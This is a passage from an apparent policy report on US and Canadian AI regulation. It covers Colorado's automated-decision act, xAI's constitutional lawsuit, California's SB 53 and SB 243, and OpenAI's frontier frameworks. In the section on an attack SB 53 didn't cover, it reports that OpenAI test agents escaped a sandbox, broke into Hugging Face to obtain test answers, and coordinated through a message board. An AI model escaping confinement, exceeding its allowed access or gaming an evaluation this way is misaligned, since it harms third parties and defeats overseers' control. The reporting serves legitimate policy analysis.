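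The theory against Eightfold would also be harder to apply to a general-purpose developer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about consumers for the purpose of supplying reports to others. Eightfold sells assessments of job applicants, while a general-purpose developer sells text generation for thousands of uses. That purpose would be easier to establish if the developer marketed its model for candidate screening.

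A suit against a vendor could still affect the developer. Either side could subpoena the developer's test results or records of changes to the model, and a vendor that lost might demand better testing before renewing its contract with the developer. This pressure would come from ordinary discrimination or consumer law, so it would exist even if Colorado had never passed an AI act.

### Colorado's enforcement capacity

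Under the text the Colorado General Assembly passed, only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties on notice, documentation, records and human review. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and treats each affected consumer as a separate violation. If the Denver employer rejected 370 of its 400 applicants on their scores and sent none of them the required explanation, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $7.4 million.

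A first-time violator would probably pay nothing. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, the office must send it a notice and can sue only if the company fails to correct the violation within 60 days. The employer could send all 370 explanations in that time. The attorney general can skip the waiting period for repeated or knowing violations if the office can demonstrate them. Knowledge is hard to prove against a company that never asked whether the law applied to it, so the exception is mainly a risk for companies that received advice and ignored it.

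The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming that the act would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time post, or about sixteen hours a week. If an investigation took 200 hours, that would be enough time for about four a year. Capacity may be greater, because existing staff can help and the duties apply for only half of that fiscal year. Even so, the office can't routinely inspect the state's employers, let alone their suppliers.

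Limited staff will also influence which cases the office chooses. An investigator can show that an employer sent no explanation by asking for a copy. To show that a frontier developer withheld required documentation, the office would first have to prove that the company counts as a developer under the statute, which may depend on its marketing, its contracts and what its employees knew. The company could afford to contest each point. The first cases are therefore likely to involve deployers, or vendors that openly sell hiring or lending products.

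The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that, at a May hearing before the act passed, some witnesses criticised the cure period and argued that people needed a right to sue because the attorney general's office had limited resources. Supporters replied that major amendments would undermine a compromise that had taken six months to negotiate. The final act creates no new right to sue.

Colorado's law avoids part of New York City's problem by requiring employers to tell rejected applicants that the software played a part, which will give applicants more information on which to base a complaint. The requirement helps less when an employer sends nothing, because its applicants may never learn that it used the software. Colorado's office will need to look for such employers if it wants to avoid the bias in New York City's reviews, which concentrated on companies that had already published something.

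The notices may matter more in private lawsuits. The act leaves existing discrimination law in place, and a rejected applicant can ask for the name of the software and its developer. Deployers must also keep records for at least three years. An applicant in Denver could use this information to sue the vendor, as Mobley did in California. The disclosure would usually identify the company that sold the hiring product, not the one that trained the underlying model.

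From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has filed and how many cure periods it has offered, with separate figures for developers and deployers. These will be the first official figures on how often the state acts against developers. There may be only two reports, because the reporting requirement expires on 1 January 2030 along with the cure period. The developer figures will include vendors, so readers will have to check individual cases to find any action against a frontier developer.

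## The xAI lawsuit and the campaign against state rules

Plaintiffs suing over automated decisions have so far not targeted frontier developers, but one frontier developer has sued to block a state law. On 9 April 2026, less than three months before Colorado's 2024 act was due to start, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop him from enforcing it. The case shows that a law aimed mostly at deployers can worry a frontier developer enough to sue. It is weaker evidence that the law would have changed xAI's model, Grok, because xAI had legal reasons to describe the act's effects as broadly as possible. Colorado replaced the act five weeks after xAI sued, though the state's governor and attorney general had wanted to change it since 2024.

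### What xAI said would change

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Grok as a high-risk system because people use it to make consequential decisions or rely on it in making them. Recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and analyse candidates' social media profiles, for example, and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. xAI also has customers in Colorado, so it concluded that it was a developer under the act and owed consumers reasonable care.

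This is a plausible reading of the 2024 act, but xAI also needed it to bring the case. A company can challenge a law before anyone enforces it only if the law arguably covers what the company does. If xAI had described Grok as only a component of other companies' products, the court might have dismissed the case for lack of standing. A developer facing a penalty under the same act would have had a strong incentive to argue that the act didn't cover it.

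xAI said that complying would mean redesigning, retraining or constraining Grok. It gave examples at several stages of development:

- **Training data:** changing how much weight different datasets get, or adding mirrored examples, so that data containing "he worked as an engineer" also contains "she worked as an engineer"
- **Architecture:** suppressing the parts of the network that contribute most to biased outputs
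- **Fine-tuning:** using reinforcement learning to teach the model not to produce biased results
- **System prompts:** rewording them to counteract bias
- **Guardrails:** hard-coding more limits on its responses.

xAI claimed that every way of exercising reasonable care involves altering the training data, the architecture or the fine-tuning. Its own examples contradict this, since a company can rewrite a system prompt without retraining anything, and a vendor that builds on Grok can often do it without xAI's help. The act also let developers earn a presumption of reasonable care largely through documentation.

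xAI's contracts suggest an even cheaper response. Its consumer terms prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" about matters such as credit, employment, housing and medical care, but its business terms contain no such ban. Because the act's duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, xAI could probably have avoided much of it by extending the consumer ban to businesses. That would have cost it sales, because it said that business customers were already using Grok for consequential decisions and that it was signing up more in lending, insurance and housing. But Grok itself would have stayed the same.

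In its complaint, xAI says retraining would require "significant economic and engineering investment" but gives no cost estimate. It also says it would have to alter its products nationwide. This would support the idea that one state's rule can change a model everywhere, but xAI's claim that Colorado was regulating other states depended on this assertion. Cost estimates are also missing for the replacement act. Crenshaw complained in October that the Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses.

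### Speech or decisions

Two of xAI's six constitutional claims rest on the First Amendment. xAI argues that training a model is expression, like designing a video game or curating a social media feed, both of which the Supreme Court has treated as protected speech. Grok's published instructions, for example, include not shying away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. xAI therefore argues that a duty to prevent discriminatory results would force the company to express Colorado's opinions about fairness.

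Some of xAI's evidence that models express their makers' values is weak. For example, xAI cites a blogger who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up a car. Only Grok's answer was to drive, and xAI attributes the other answers to "some form of eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the other answers failed to account for the need to bring the car.

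Colorado hasn't yet had to answer these claims in court. Its best argument is probably that the act regulated decisions, and covered speech only where it helped to make them. Discrimination law has always restricted some speech on this basis. The Supreme Court noted in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". The Denver applicant's score of 61 looks more like part of a hiring procedure than an opinion that xAI or anyone else wanted to publish. xAI also objects that the act singled out subjects such as employment and housing and left out protein folding, but every employment law is also limited to a particular subject.

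xAI could reply that the duty fell on the developer as well as the employer, and that the model that scores résumés also answers questions about politics. If the only way to make the scores fairer is to retrain Grok, Colorado would be changing both. If a vendor's instructions or a contract term would do, the effect on Grok's other answers largely disappears. xAI's speech claim is therefore much stronger if compliance requires retraining, which gives it another reason to describe the act that way.

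The second speech claim is about the disclosures the act requires. States can generally require sellers to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. xAI argues that this rule covers only advertising, and that explaining how it reduces algorithmic discrimination would force it to take sides in a dispute about what discrimination is. The objection about taking sides has some force for documents about bias, but much less for a summary of the types of training data.

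xAI also argues that the disclosures are unnecessary because developers and academics already publish similar information. Its best example is a 2023 test in which Anthropic gave Claude 2 simulated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to extend someone's credit, and found that the model sometimes favoured women and people who weren't white. The test came out before Colorado's act, so a frontier developer had examined its model's decisions about people without the act requiring it. But xAI is badly placed to rely on other companies' openness, given its own poor showing in the 2025 Transparency Index.

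### The other constitutional claims

xAI's equal-protection claim attacks an exemption in the act. The definition of algorithmic discrimination left out the use of a system for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. xAI says this favoured some uses of race over others, and that a developer could escape the duty of care by rebuilding its model to promote diversity.

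The second part is weak. A general-purpose model like Grok has thousands of purposes, so it could hardly qualify as a system used solely to widen a pool. Widening a pool can also mean inviting more people to apply without favouring any of them when the employer chooses. Still, the exemption was probably the act's most vulnerable part, because the Supreme Court has become much less tolerant of race-conscious policies since it ruled against them in university admissions in 2023. Even if a court had agreed with xAI, it might have struck out only the exemption.

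Two claims concern interstate commerce. xAI argues that if a Colorado resident visited an out-of-state clinic that used Grok for a medical decision, Colorado would be regulating a transaction between companies with no offices in the state. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that restricted the sale of pork according to how farmers in other states kept their pigs. xAI sells to people in Colorado, and a court could read the act as excluding the clinic. xAI would also have to prove that the burden on commerce clearly exceeded the local benefits, which is hard to show without a cost estimate.

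The remaining claim is that the act was too vague. Courts apply the "reasonable care" standard every day, though it is less clear what it requires of someone training a language model. xAI also says that the definition of a high-risk system is too vague to follow, after stating confidently that Grok meets it. These two arguments weaken each other, although lawyers may make inconsistent arguments in the alternative.

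### A pause that may cover the new law

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed the same day. According to the docket published in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, this was easy because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal-protection case that the US attorney general certifies as of general public importance.

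The Justice Department focused mainly on deployers, arguing that the act would coerce them into "demographic-conscious use of AI" because an employer worried about liability would adjust its system until the disparities disappeared. xAI had instead predicted changes to the model's training. The Justice Department's prediction fits a rule on deployers better, and xAI would not have to change anything if employers could make the adjustments themselves.

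Weiser's office joined the request for a pause, and a magistrate judge ordered one on 27 April. The order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over violations of the 2024 act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it from the same legislative session. SB 26-189 replaced the act in that session, so the pause appears to cover the new law too.

The pause lasts until fourteen days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction, and the state cannot later enforce the law against companies for anything they do before then. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make that request and, if necessary, amend its complaint. If the state adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI's deadline is 28 January 2027. If the court then rules on 30 April, the attorney general could never act on violations on or before 14 May.

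As of 16 November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket showed no injunction request or amended complaint. xAI hadn't missed a deadline, because the rules weren't final. According to Davis Polk, the act takes effect on 1 January only if the attorney general completes the rules by then, so a delay might postpone the law as well as xAI's deadline.

The order doesn't limit the pause to violations by xAI, so on its face it also protects the Denver employer, though a court might apply it only to xAI because no other company is in the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent the autumn asking for a binding grace period, and businesses may already have one. The order doesn't suspend the duties or stop applicants from suing under discrimination law, but it makes it even harder to learn anything from how companies behave in early 2027.

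Colorado's secretary of state, Jena Griswold, will inherit the case as the next attorney general. She won the November election, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. Weiser had criticised the 2024 act and agreed to the pause. Griswold could defend the new law more aggressively or ask the court to narrow the order.

If xAI continues the lawsuit, it will have less to challenge, because most of its complaint depended on the duty of care, which is gone. The disclosure claim could survive, though the new documentation is closer to ordinary product information. xAI would also have to show that it counts as a developer under the narrower definition. Its statement in the complaint that business customers use Grok to make consequential decisions could help it do so. But that statement would also make it harder for xAI to deny "actual knowledge" of such uses if Colorado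 ever tried to enforce the documentation rules against it.

### The executive order and preemption

The Justice Department's intervention followed from a policy President Trump set four months earlier. His executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, said that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results". As xAI quotes it, the order created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". Weiser said he would challenge the order if the administration withheld federal money from Colorado over the act.

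An executive order can't repeal a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. None of xAI's six claims alleges preemption, because there was no federal AI statute for Colorado's act to conflict with. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that again called for one national standard, but when xAI sued, Congress had not passed any of the bills to create one.

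The July proposal that Sequeira reported shows that the federal campaign has outlasted its main target. Colorado's replacement act gives the administration less to object to, because telling an applicant that software produced a score doesn't require anyone to change the score.

State rules remained in place in late 2026, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's and California's duties to start on schedule. But a model developer has less reason to spend money preparing documents for Colorado if it thinks Congress might soon preempt the state's requirements. This effect is probably small for documents that the EU or large customers want anyway, and larger for anything that only Colorado requires.

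### Who narrowed Colorado's law

There is evidence that xAI's suit did not force Colorado's legislature to pass a narrower law, although the legislature did so within weeks of the suit. Most of that evidence comes from xAI's own complaint, which lists officials' earlier objections to the original act to show how flawed it was.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Polis signs the act but objects that it regulates results regardless of intent |
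| June 2024 | Polis, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, say they will revise it |
| May 2025 | Polis, Weiser and four other Colorado politicians ask for a delay until January 2027 |
| August 2025 | Weiser calls the act "really problematic"; legislators consider replacing most of it but only delay it |
| October 2025 | Polis convenes a working group |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump's executive order criticises the act |
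| 17 March 2026 | The working group publishes a replacement bill |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues |
| 24–27 April 2026 | The Justice Department joins the case; the court pauses enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs SB 26-189 |

According to xAI, the working group's March draft already removed the requirement to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and narrowed what developers had to disclose. Those are the two changes a frontier developer would have wanted most, and the group proposed them 23 days before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't explain them. Nor can the executive order explain why Polis convened the group, since he did so two months before Trump signed it. The order may have influenced the group's later discussions.

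The group also included people with no obvious interest in protecting xAI. ArcaMax quotes two members, the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and a policy officer at the Community Economic Defense Project. The policy officer said the group would keep the framework "centered on consumers". In May, the bill's supporters cited six months of negotiation, which puts the bill's origins well before the suit.

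The suit could still have affected whether the bill passed. Task force members told ArcaMax in March that they had no process for getting it through the legislature, and nobody had introduced it when xAI sued. A similar attempt had failed the previous August. The suit gave legislators another reason to act, but they were already running out of time, since the session ended in mid-May and the 2024 act was due to start on 30 June. Judging by this sequence, I think the suit had little influence on the new law's content and perhaps some on how quickly it passed.

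Industry lobbying is harder to rule out as a cause because it started earlier. xAI cites 2024 warnings that the act would harm innovation, which came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. Polis raised the same concern when he signed the act. He may have been responding to these groups or may simply have agreed with them.

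Similar bills failed or were narrowed in other states before anyone sued. A December 2024 draft of Texas's law contained a duty of care like Colorado's, but the version that passed six months later prohibits only intentional discrimination. Virginia's governor vetoed his state's bill in March 2025. Connecticut's Senate passed bills in 2024 and 2025, but the House never voted on them after Governor Ned Lamont objected. Duties like Colorado's were therefore politically vulnerable even without a lawsuit, though these outcomes don't show how much frontier developers did to defeat them.

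### Lobbying over the new definition

After the repeal, the industry turned its attention to the rules for the new act. The clearest evidence of what frontier developers might want comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. In its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), BSA supports the act's overall goals and its separate duties for developers and deployers. But it asks for a rule that a company isn't a developer merely because another company uses its general-purpose tool to materially influence a consequential decision.

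NetChoice (2026), which represents internet companies, made nearly the same request, asking that a general-purpose developer not become a statutory developer when a customer "independently configures" the technology for such decisions. CCIA's proposals on actual knowledge would have a similar effect. All three groups wanted to keep general-purpose developers outside the definition, and none of their requests involves changing a model.

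The groups' wording would matter in borderline cases. Under NetChoice's wording, the act might still cover a model developer that helped the Denver vendor set up its résumé screener, because the vendor wouldn't have configured it independently. BSA suggests limiting the act to technology that companies specifically intend or contract for consequential decisions. That limit would still cover a developer whose contract names résumé screening, but might exclude one that only published a guide to ranking candidates.

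BSA's members have different interests, and its position on this point serves OpenAI better than it serves vendors that buy from OpenAI. Its members also include Workday, the defendant in the *Mobley* case. A vendor like Workday remains a statutory developer under BSA's proposal. If it builds on another company's general-purpose model, the proposal would also weaken its case for getting documentation from that model's developer.

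Arguments from xAI's suit have also been raised in Colorado's rulemaking. NetChoice warned that requiring deployers to disclose anything beyond "factual and uncontroversial content" would trigger stricter First Amendment review. Colorado can reduce that risk by requiring less information about how systems treat different groups, but applicants and vendors would then learn less.

If the trade groups persuade Colorado to adopt a clear exclusion for general-purpose models, xAI will have a harder time showing that the new act covers Grok, which it must do to have standing to challenge the act.

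## State and provincial rules that bind model developers directly

California, New York and Illinois have written laws for frontier developers that clearly cover companies like OpenAI, so there is little of the dispute seen in Colorado over who counts as a developer. Other rules bind whoever operates a chatbot, including OpenAI and Google because they run ChatGPT and Gemini themselves. So far, the laws that name developers have mostly changed the developers' documents. The larger changes, to products and to at least one model, came where a developer served the public directly, and lawsuits over deaths probably explain more of those changes than the statutes do.

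### What the developer laws require

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; starts 1 January 2027 |
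| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Large frontier developers | Similar framework and incident reports | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Public summary of training data | In force since 1 January 2026; xAI failed to get an early injunction and appealed |

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, and then follow it. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models, by default every three months.

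The company decides what goes into its framework. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", so a developer can reduce what it must comply with by promising less. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "disclosure of intentions" and argues that catastrophic risk warrants verified compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the design as a way of learning: companies know the most about the technology, so they choose and disclose their practices, officials check them, and later laws can draw on the evidence.

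The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. The Denver employer could in theory face a larger total penalty under Colorado law for not sending its explanations.

New York's and Illinois's laws closely follow California's. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same emphasis on published safety frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. If many developers follow the strictest common standard, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects, it will be very hard to attribute any change to New York's or Illinois's law alone, because a document written for California will meet most of the requirements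 of all three.

### Old promises in new documents

The major developers were already doing most of what SB 53 made compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, acknowledges that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, but justifies the law by saying that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient.

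The clearest sign of SB 53's influence is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which states that it is the company's framework under that law. OpenAI's use policies and main contract contain no similar statement about Colorado.

OpenAI also uses the framework as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so California's law only partly explains its contents. The wording helps separate the two influences. The framework covers the four risk categories in the EU's code, which are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definitions draw on California's SB 53. It takes its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from that law, and its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, the same four crimes that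 SB 53 lists.

The document reflects less new conduct than its length suggests. OpenAI still uses its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework to define its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The new framework adds manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation, and most of its risk tiers for loss of control, as exploratory.

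Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California and the EU. Keeping legal and voluntary documents apart is a sensible way to deal with conflicting definitions. However, when a law binds a company to whatever its framework promises, the company has a reason to put its more ambitious promises elsewhere or not make them. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, recently warned that many frontier developers are quietly retreating from their commitments. Competition could explain that retreat at least as well as SB 53.

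### Two alleged breaches

The first accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this level required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them.

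OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. It relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. That seems right, because a promise does little to constrain a company that can decide after the release what the promise meant.

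The second accusation concerns the new framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of the four categories. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

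OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law, and the wording of its framework gives it some room to argue this. In the framework, OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and says it is still developing a method for manipulation risk. That excuse is weaker for loss of control, because OpenAI writes that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of that risk.

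In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whether or not these releases broke the law, they suggest that OpenAI had not yet made the new framework part of its model reporting. SB 53 did give an outside group a legal standard to hold the company to. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a wider pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model.

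### An attack that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using, and 700 joined the attack.

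This looks like exactly what a frontier safety law is for, yet a state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. For the fourth, all of the following must be true:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
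- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour
- the way it happened showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet here. They also object that officials would often need a report to find out whether the conditions for requiring one were met.

A wider definition might not have made the news public sooner. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach and well within SB 53's usual 15-day limit. The report also would not have needed much detail. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says it must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model.

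It is hard to tell whether any developer has reported anything else, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor anonymised summaries, but it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

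The attack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover an attack on the developer itself. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure.

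If California adopted the proposal, SB 53 would apply to testing, a deeper part of developers' work than any it has visibly changed so far. But the pressure for the proposal came from the incident. Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own safety rules because of the attack, though no state had required it to.

### Training data and xAI's other lawsuit

California's AB 2013 requires a public, high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including whether they contain personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. The duty clearly falls on the company that trained the model. The summary overlaps with what Colorado requires statutory developers to tell deployers, but an employer in Denver can read it without proving that the company counts as a developer under Colorado law.

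The summary may not help much, because a developer can disclose that its data includes personal information without saying what kind. AB 2013 also hasn't had an obvious effect on model cards, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card still lacked that detail eight months after the law took effect. But a developer can comply on a separate page, so the card is weak evidence about the law's overall effect.

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in late 2025. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, summarises its argument that datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public", so that making companies describe them gives away trade secrets and compels them to speak. The district court refused a preliminary injunction, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A ruling for xAI there could weaken transparency laws well beyond California.

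The lawsuit is some evidence that the law requires something new. A company has little reason to sue to avoid publishing what it already publishes, and xAI had disclosed nothing about its training data when researchers compiled the 2025 Transparency Index. Its position in California also fits poorly with its later complaint in Colorado, where it argued that disclosure was unnecessary partly because developers already publish similar information. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because the Colorado argument was mainly about bias.

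AB 2013 probably changed less for developers that were already more open. Any new detail in disclosures could well be a response to the EU's training-data summary requirement instead, which took effect five months earlier.

### Chatbots that developers run themselves

A frontier developer that offers a chatbot to the public is also a deployer, like the Denver employer. It has users, can see their conversations, and can't tell a regulator that another company decided how to use the model.

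California's SB 243 applies to operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT arguably fits this definition. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

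OpenAI made several changes to ChatGPT around the time the law passed.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Law, lawsuit or inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | A senator introduces SB 243 |
| 4 August 2025 | ChatGPT starts suggesting breaks in long sessions | |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI says parental controls are coming | The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI |
| 5 September 2025 | | California's and Delaware's attorneys general write to OpenAI about safety |
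| 11 September 2025 | | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about chatbots and children |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces age prediction | |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls launch | |
| 13 October 2025 | | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI reports retraining its model for conversations about suicide and distress | |
| 1 January 2026 | | SB 243 takes effect |
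| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction begins to roll out | |

The private lawsuit is a more likely cause of the parental controls than SB 243. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to their 16-year-old son's suicide, and OpenAI announced the controls on the day they sued. SB 243 doesn't require parental controls, and Newsom hadn't signed it when OpenAI launched them.

SB 243 is an even weaker explanation for age prediction. Its duties toward minors apply when an operator knows that a user is a minor, which, like Colorado's "actual knowledge" standard, gives a company a reason not to find out. OpenAI instead built a system to estimate its users' ages, and so took on more knowledge and possibly more duties. Fear of another lawsuit and pressure from the federal inquiry are both better explanations for that choice.

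Break reminders are closer to what the law requires, and OpenAI released them after the bill was introduced and before the lawsuit. But it offered them to adults too, and presented them as part of a wider effort to discourage unhealthy use.

The most fundamental change came in October, when OpenAI said that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to change how its model responds to people in distress, and that the new version gave undesirable answers 65 to 80 per cent less often. These were OpenAI's own measurements, but it clearly changed its training on a subject covered by SB 243, a state law that legislators were then completing. OpenAI could have complied with that law by using filters and publishing a protocol, so the law can't fully explain why it retrained the model. Retraining may also protect teenagers who use other companies' apps built on the same model, which ChatGPT's parental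 controls can't do.

SB 243 lets users sue, which raises the expected cost of the same failures that had already brought OpenAI into court. The law may do more to keep these protections in place than it did to create them.

Colorado passed its own chatbot law, HB 26-1263, in 2026. The attorney general's office is writing rules for both this law and the state's automated-decision law, and EPIC and its partners asked for stronger rules under both. Comparing the two laws' effects will be useful because the same office will enforce both, but the automated-decision law is aimed mainly at deployers, while the chatbot law can reach a frontier developer's main consumer product. OpenAI introduced its most visible protections for teenagers before the chatbot law passed, so only later changes can count as evidence of that law's effect.

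Attorneys general have also used older powers over OpenAI. The company needed the consent of California's and Delaware's attorneys general to restructure its for-profit business. In October 2025 they agreed not to object after OpenAI made several commitments, including that its safety committee could halt a model's release. This commitment affects testing and release decisions, which no deployer law has done. Like SB 53, though, it largely turned an existing practice into an obligation, because OpenAI had given the committee the power to delay releases the year before.

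### Canadian privacy law and ChatGPT

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT in April 2023 after a complaint, and the privacy authorities in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the next month. They set out to examine whether OpenAI had valid consent to collect and use Canadians' personal information, and whether it met its duties on openness, access, accuracy and accountability.

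These questions concern the model itself more than anything in Colorado's act does. A requirement for consent could limit which web pages a developer trains on. A duty of accuracy is hard to meet when a language model invents facts about a real person, because there is no database entry to correct. The developer can block answers about that person, which is a product control, or try to change what the model has learned. A commitment to explain data use more clearly would affect only documents.

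The provinces add enforcement power. The federal commissioner can recommend changes and go to court but can't fine a company under the main private-sector privacy law. British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, and Quebec can impose administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The four authorities had previously jointly investigated Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that collected photographs from the internet. Clearview stopped serving Canadian customers during the investigation, and the three provincial authorities later ordered it to stop collecting images of people in their provinces.

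Any changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's privacy settings are hard to attribute to Canada alone, because Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT a few days before the Canadian investigation began. Within a month, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. It also let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. A later change would be easier to trace to the Canadian authorities if OpenAI made a commitment that named them, or offered a control first or only in Canada.

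### Suing developers under general law

California's strongest action against a frontier developer doesn't appear to depend on its frontier law, SB 53. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

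The state argues that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. That is close to a breach of SB 53's central duty, to follow a published framework, which suggests that older law on misleading statements already covered some of the same conduct. SB 53 adds a requirement that large developers publish a framework.

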